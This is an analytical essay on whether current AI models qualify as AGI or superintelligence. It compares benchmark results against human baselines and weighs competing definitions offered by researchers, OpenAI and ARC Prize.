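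Several newer models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with the adapter, so the newer scores probably also depend on harnesses suited to each model. A high score on one set of puzzles can be a poor guide to performance on another. In the same list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

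### Applying an average

The percentages in the profile come from unrelated scales, so their average would be meaningless. Artificial Analysis (2026) averages nine tests more carefully in its Intelligence Index, where knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Fable 5.2 later took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS.

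The index ranks models against each other but has no human score, so nobody can tell whether a score of 65 is above or below human level. Coding and science make up half of it, and it includes no physical work. Its physics component is now a revised set of 40 difficult CritPt questions, so new results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

An average can also stay the same while the profile changes. On an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. TNW reports that its hallucination rate on a knowledge test had fallen from 92% to 51%, and that it had gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks. But it had lost roughly as many on a test weighted by economic value. In the standard Elo formula, a model that is 80 points behind wins

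1 / (1 + 10<sup>80/400</sup>) ≈ 39%

of direct comparisons. A company that wanted the second kind of work might therefore have preferred the older model, even though the two had the same average.

### Counting the domains passed

The share of domains a model passes is easier to estimate, but it depends on whether passing means beating a typical adult or the best human.

A typical adult would score close to zero on FrontierMath or ExploitBench, so we can infer without a formal baseline that models do better. The same is probably true of Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Science and GDPx. Including the conversation test and the Jacobian conjecture, models have seven passes. They lost to people at scoring philosophical arguments. The other four results are undecided, including ARC-AGI-3, where the outcome depends on the harness.

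Against the best humans, the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is the only clear pass, and the philosophical task is a clear failure.

| Comparator | Passed | Failed | Undecided | Possible share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 7 | 1 | 4 | 58% to 92% |
| Best human | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8% to 92% |

So the best models exceed a typical adult on most of this list, even if every undecided case goes against them. Counting the two mathematical entries as one would still leave a majority, with six passes out of eleven. But the evidence doesn't establish that the models exceed the best humans on most of the list, because the range from 8% to 92% is compatible with almost any view.

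These shares also overstate what any single system can do, because the profile takes the best result for each task from several models. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, well below the figures in the profile. The tasks aren't a random sample either. Most have answers that software or experts can check, and none involves caring for someone, settling a dispute or managing an organisation for a year.

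### Looking for the weakest domain

A model fails the minimum rule if there is even one domain in which it is not superhuman. If METR's result for philosophical arguments is right, the best models fail it. METR's judgement tests are small, but overturning this conclusion would require showing that models now do well in them and in every other domain.

GDPx has the lowest percentage in the profile, but we can't call it the weakest domain without knowing how people would score. The minimum rule would also imply that no individual person has general intelligence, because everyone is very bad at something.

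### The case that AGI has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI, and they based their case on that comparison with individual people. As Johnson explains, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a human-like design.

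They divide the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve

They consider the first two tiers met. They don't require the third, because we don't expect it of people before calling them intelligent. They also don't think a system needs a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

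Memory is a harder case than movement. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, whereas nearly everyone keeps learning from experience. Chen and his co-authors could answer with Drexler's example of a scientist who can no longer form memories but is still intelligent. That is a good reply about intelligence, but such a scientist could no longer do many jobs.

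OpenAI makes a stronger claim about work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company thinks the model likely marks the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The quotation in the title is how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing.

The published scores don't establish that today's general models meet the charter's threshold. On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored well under half, and the announcement doesn't compare it with office workers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it answered 62.5% of a set of financial and data questions correctly on all five attempts. To judge whether it meets the threshold, we would need to know how often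 professional analysts get the same questions right, and then repeat the comparison across most paid work.

### The case that superintelligence has arrived

Smith thinks the debate about AGI has hidden a more important development. Computers have long had superhuman speed and memory, he argues, but they could not apply those strengths widely until language models enabled them to use language and handle concepts well enough. A model can now read an entire scientific literature in minutes, or work as an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

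He accepts that people are still better than AI at some things, but says that animals are also better than people at some things. Chimpanzees have better working memories than humans, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can, yet nobody denies that humans are more intelligent. He also suspects that AI may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at judgement and taste, because humans may already be close to the limit there.

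One objection to Smith's argument is that a person with a laptop also combines human language with a computer's speed and memory, so by that standard superintelligence would have arrived decades ago. Smith has a reasonable answer, which is that a person with a laptop still has to read at human speed, while a model can apply its understanding to thousands of papers at once. His argument shows that models have some superhuman abilities that are useful in many fields. But it doesn't show that they exceed people in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires, and Smith admits that they don't.

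### Those who decline to call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It calls GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone and says the model surpassed human efficiency in ARC Prize's games. But those games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to TNW, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

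The profile doesn't show whether any model meets the threshold Marcus set in his bet with Brundage, because no entry tests whether a model can follow a film or write a good book. There is some evidence about legal briefs. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate on a legal test where an invented citation scores zero, but that comparison doesn't show whether Astra passes most assignments.

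Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for ASI, but they take current systems seriously. Their list of recent achievements includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system. They still describe AGI as something that may come within a decade and ASI as a later stage.

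| Position | Implied threshold | Does the evidence meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks: AGI is here | broad competence comparable to one person's | probably, if lasting memory isn't essential |
| OpenAI: AGI has probably begun | better than humans at most valuable work | not shown |
| Smith: superintelligence is here | human-level language with some abilities far beyond any person's | yes |
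| ARC Prize: too little evidence of AGI | learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | not shown |
| Marcus: terms of his bet | eight of ten chosen tasks | undecided |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI is a later stage | better than large expert organisations in virtually all domains | no |

### Where they disagree about facts

Smith and Genewein's group could agree on every score in the profile and still disagree about whether today's models are superintelligent. Both accept that models have done things no person could do and that people retain some advantages. Smith thinks the first fact is enough for superintelligence, while Genewein's group requires AI to surpass whole organisations in almost every domain. No new test result could show that either definition is wrong.

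Chen and his San Diego co-authors also disagree with ARC Prize mainly about the threshold. They ask whether a model's present abilities are as broad as a person's, while ARC Prize asks whether the model could learn the abilities it lacks as efficiently as a person could. A model could meet the first threshold but learn too inefficiently to meet the second.

OpenAI's claim is different because it depends on a fact about the economy, namely whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. Once someone specifies how to measure "most", researchers could test this by sampling paid tasks, giving them to models and to qualified workers, and having employers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

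Genewein and colleagues also seem to disagree with Chen and his co-authors about the facts. The median-human bar that Genewein and colleagues set for AGI is close to the standard that Chen and his co-authors apply, yet only one group thinks AI has reached it. They may have different tasks in mind, or different estimates of how well models do them. Testing ordinary adults and one model on an agreed list of tasks would show which explanation is right.

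Smith wrote in a later essay that AI is improving rapidly in every cognitive domain and that people's remaining advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them. METR's judgement tasks are evidence against at least the second claim, since models had improved far less on them than on checkable work.

The same essay quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI can far exceed people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that in many others, people already perform near the limit and chance causes most of the remaining errors. Chollet similarly says that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because further rounding matters little once the ball is nearly round.

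If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a threshold that requires AI to beat the best humans by a wide margin in virtually all domains may be impossible to meet. A system could still meet Yudkowsky's definition by performing optimally where people already do. One test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is their prediction that AI will be unable to meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A forecasting contest over several years, with the same questions and information for both sides, could test that prediction.
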